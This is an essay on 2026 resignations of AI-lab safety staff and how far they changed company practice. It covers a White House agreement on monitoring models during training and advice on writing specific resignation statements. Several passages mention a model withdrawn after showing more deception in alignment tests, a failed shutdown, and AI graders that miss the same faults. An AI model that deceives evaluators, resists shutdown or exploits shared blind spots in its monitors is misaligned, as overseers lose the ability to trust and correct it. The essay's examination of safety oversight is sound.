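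The order of events doesn't show that Coxon caused the change. In early June, Anthropic had already called for slowing or suspending development, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026). In late July, Altman said developers might need to slow down voluntarily, and Amodei signed the employees' petition about pacing AI development. In a September post reprinted in NDTV's *Musk, Altman Say They Agree With Anthropic CEO On Slowing Down AI* (2026), Altman described pacing as a main topic of discussion at OpenAI "in recent weeks". Representatives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had met regularly since July to discuss a joint safety standards body, according to Exame's *Trégua dos titãs* (2026).

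Amodei's two main reasons for his greater caution were AI's growing ability to improve itself and the attack on Hugging Face, not a resignation. But a chief executive has little reason to credit someone who has just accused the company of gambling with people's lives. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call* makes the more modest claim that the resignation helped bring anxiety about severe AI risks into the mainstream, which fits the evidence. Coxon may have affected when Amodei published and how many people listened, even if the plan was mostly ready.

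The table shows the main events in order.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Did a resignation cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| June and July | Calls for a slowdown, the employees' petition and talks on a standards body | No, they came before the autumn resignations |
| September 8 | Coxon announces his resignation | |
| September 12 | Amodei calls for a slowdown and promises access for outside evaluators; Altman makes the same promise | Perhaps the timing; Amodei gave other reasons |
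| September | AI companies sign an agreement at the White House | Unclear; the summer's incidents are another likely cause |
| September 28 | OpenAI cancels the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Probably not; the model did badly in alignment tests |
| October 3 | Robinson publishes his essay | |

Amodei promised the evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and permissions close to those of Anthropic's internal risk teams, according to International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call*. This was the most concrete promise, and it resembled the independent assessment that Benton had publicly requested the day before. Anthropic was probably already considering such a program when Benton asked, since one day is very little time to design one.

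The White House agreement is more directly relevant to AI dependence. It encourages companies to monitor models during training, have an internal team confirm that these controls work, and bring in an independent outside auditor, according to The National's *Anthropic commits 5% stake to 'public benefit fund' amid growing AI backlash* (2026). The internal team would report to an independent committee. Such a team could check how often two AI graders miss the same fault. But the agreement is only "morally binding", and President Trump opposes AI regulation, so a company that ignored it would face few consequences beyond embarrassment.

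OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra does not appear to have been a response to Robinson, although the two stories broke in the same week. OpenAI canceled the release five days before his essay appeared. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had performed poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception, according to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*. OpenAI could have known privately that Robinson was leaving, but the test results are enough to explain the decision.

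The proposed laws also have mixed origins. Senator Grassley and his colleagues introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in 2025, long before these resignations. He tried to speed it through the Senate a few weeks after Coxon's announcement, and Anthropic circulated its draft federal bill in October. But lawmakers and companies were also responding to the attack on Hugging Face, so it is impossible to tell how much the resignations contributed.

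Coxon said at Stanford that the companies' promises to slow down are insincere and meant to prevent a mass exodus of staff. He offered no internal evidence. If he is right, the companies respond less to any one departure than to the fear that many others will follow, and an employee who organizes a joint request with colleagues may achieve more than one who leaves alone.

No public case appears to show that a departure made a company improve a specific safety process, such as by restoring human review or changing how it grades a test. The closest example is from 2024, when Kokotajlo's refusal to sign and the reporting that followed led OpenAI to change its exit terms. Those terms affect who can speak about safety, but they aren't part of testing a model.

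Things can also get worse after a resignation. Lawfare noted that OpenAI's Superalignment team dissolved almost as soon as Leike and Ilya Sutskever left. OpenAI might have closed the team even if they had stayed, but their departure left the team without its two most senior defenders.

### What a useful resignation statement contains

A public statement is more likely to lead to a specific repair if it answers five questions:

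1. Which process is the problem? "Grading of alignment tests" is more useful than "safety".
2. What did the person ask the company to do, and when?
3. Who received the request? A job title or committee is enough.
4. What was the answer, if there was one?
5. What would fix the problem, in terms that someone could later check?

The table applies these questions to Coxon's posts and Robinson's essay. It combines the three questions about the internal request because press accounts of the posts and the essay mention no specific request or answer.

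| Question | Coxon's posts | Robinson's essay |
|---|---|---|
| Which process? | None in particular; he objected to the race toward self-improving AI | Iterative deployment, with the Hugging Face attack and a failed shutdown as examples |
| What did he request, from whom, and with what answer? | No specific request reported | No specific request reported |
| What would fix it? | Other staff should rethink their work | Safety experts from other industries, and new science before much more capable systems |

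Robinson's essay does better because it names a practice, gives examples of its failure and proposes a change that outsiders can partly check, for instance by asking how many people OpenAI has hired from aviation or nuclear power. But without a record of what he asked for internally, a reader can't tell whether executives rejected his proposals or never saw them.

Coxon's posts served as a general alarm. They reached far more people but gave neither company a particular process to fix. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that he called on other staff to rethink their work, which a company can't do for them. Calcalist quotes more of the thread, including his claim that executives and senior researchers express more fear in private than in public. That claim may have helped prompt Hubinger and Marks to speak. Since Coxon worked on pretraining and hadn't seen Anthropic compromise safety,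 he probably couldn't have named a faulty test without inventing one.

In a short thread in 2024, Leike wrote that his team had been "struggling for compute", the computing power it needed for research. That one concrete detail was valuable because OpenAI had promised the team a fixed share of its compute, so journalists could check whether it had kept the promise.

If the engineer did resign after the release, a public statement might read:

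> I worked on alignment tests. In February I asked my manager, and then the compliance team, to measure how often our AI graders miss the same faults. I had received no answer when the company released the model. The company should run that measurement with planted faults, have an outside evaluator check it, and publish the result along with the share of transcripts that people read.

This answers all five questions without giving the two percentages. It still reveals something about the company's methods, so a lawyer should read it first. Before the last day, the engineer can put the full account, with the figures, in the company's files, send it to the board's safety committee, and ask a colleague who understands the problem to take over the request. The engineer should also submit any report to the California attorney general before resigning, since legal protection is less certain afterward.
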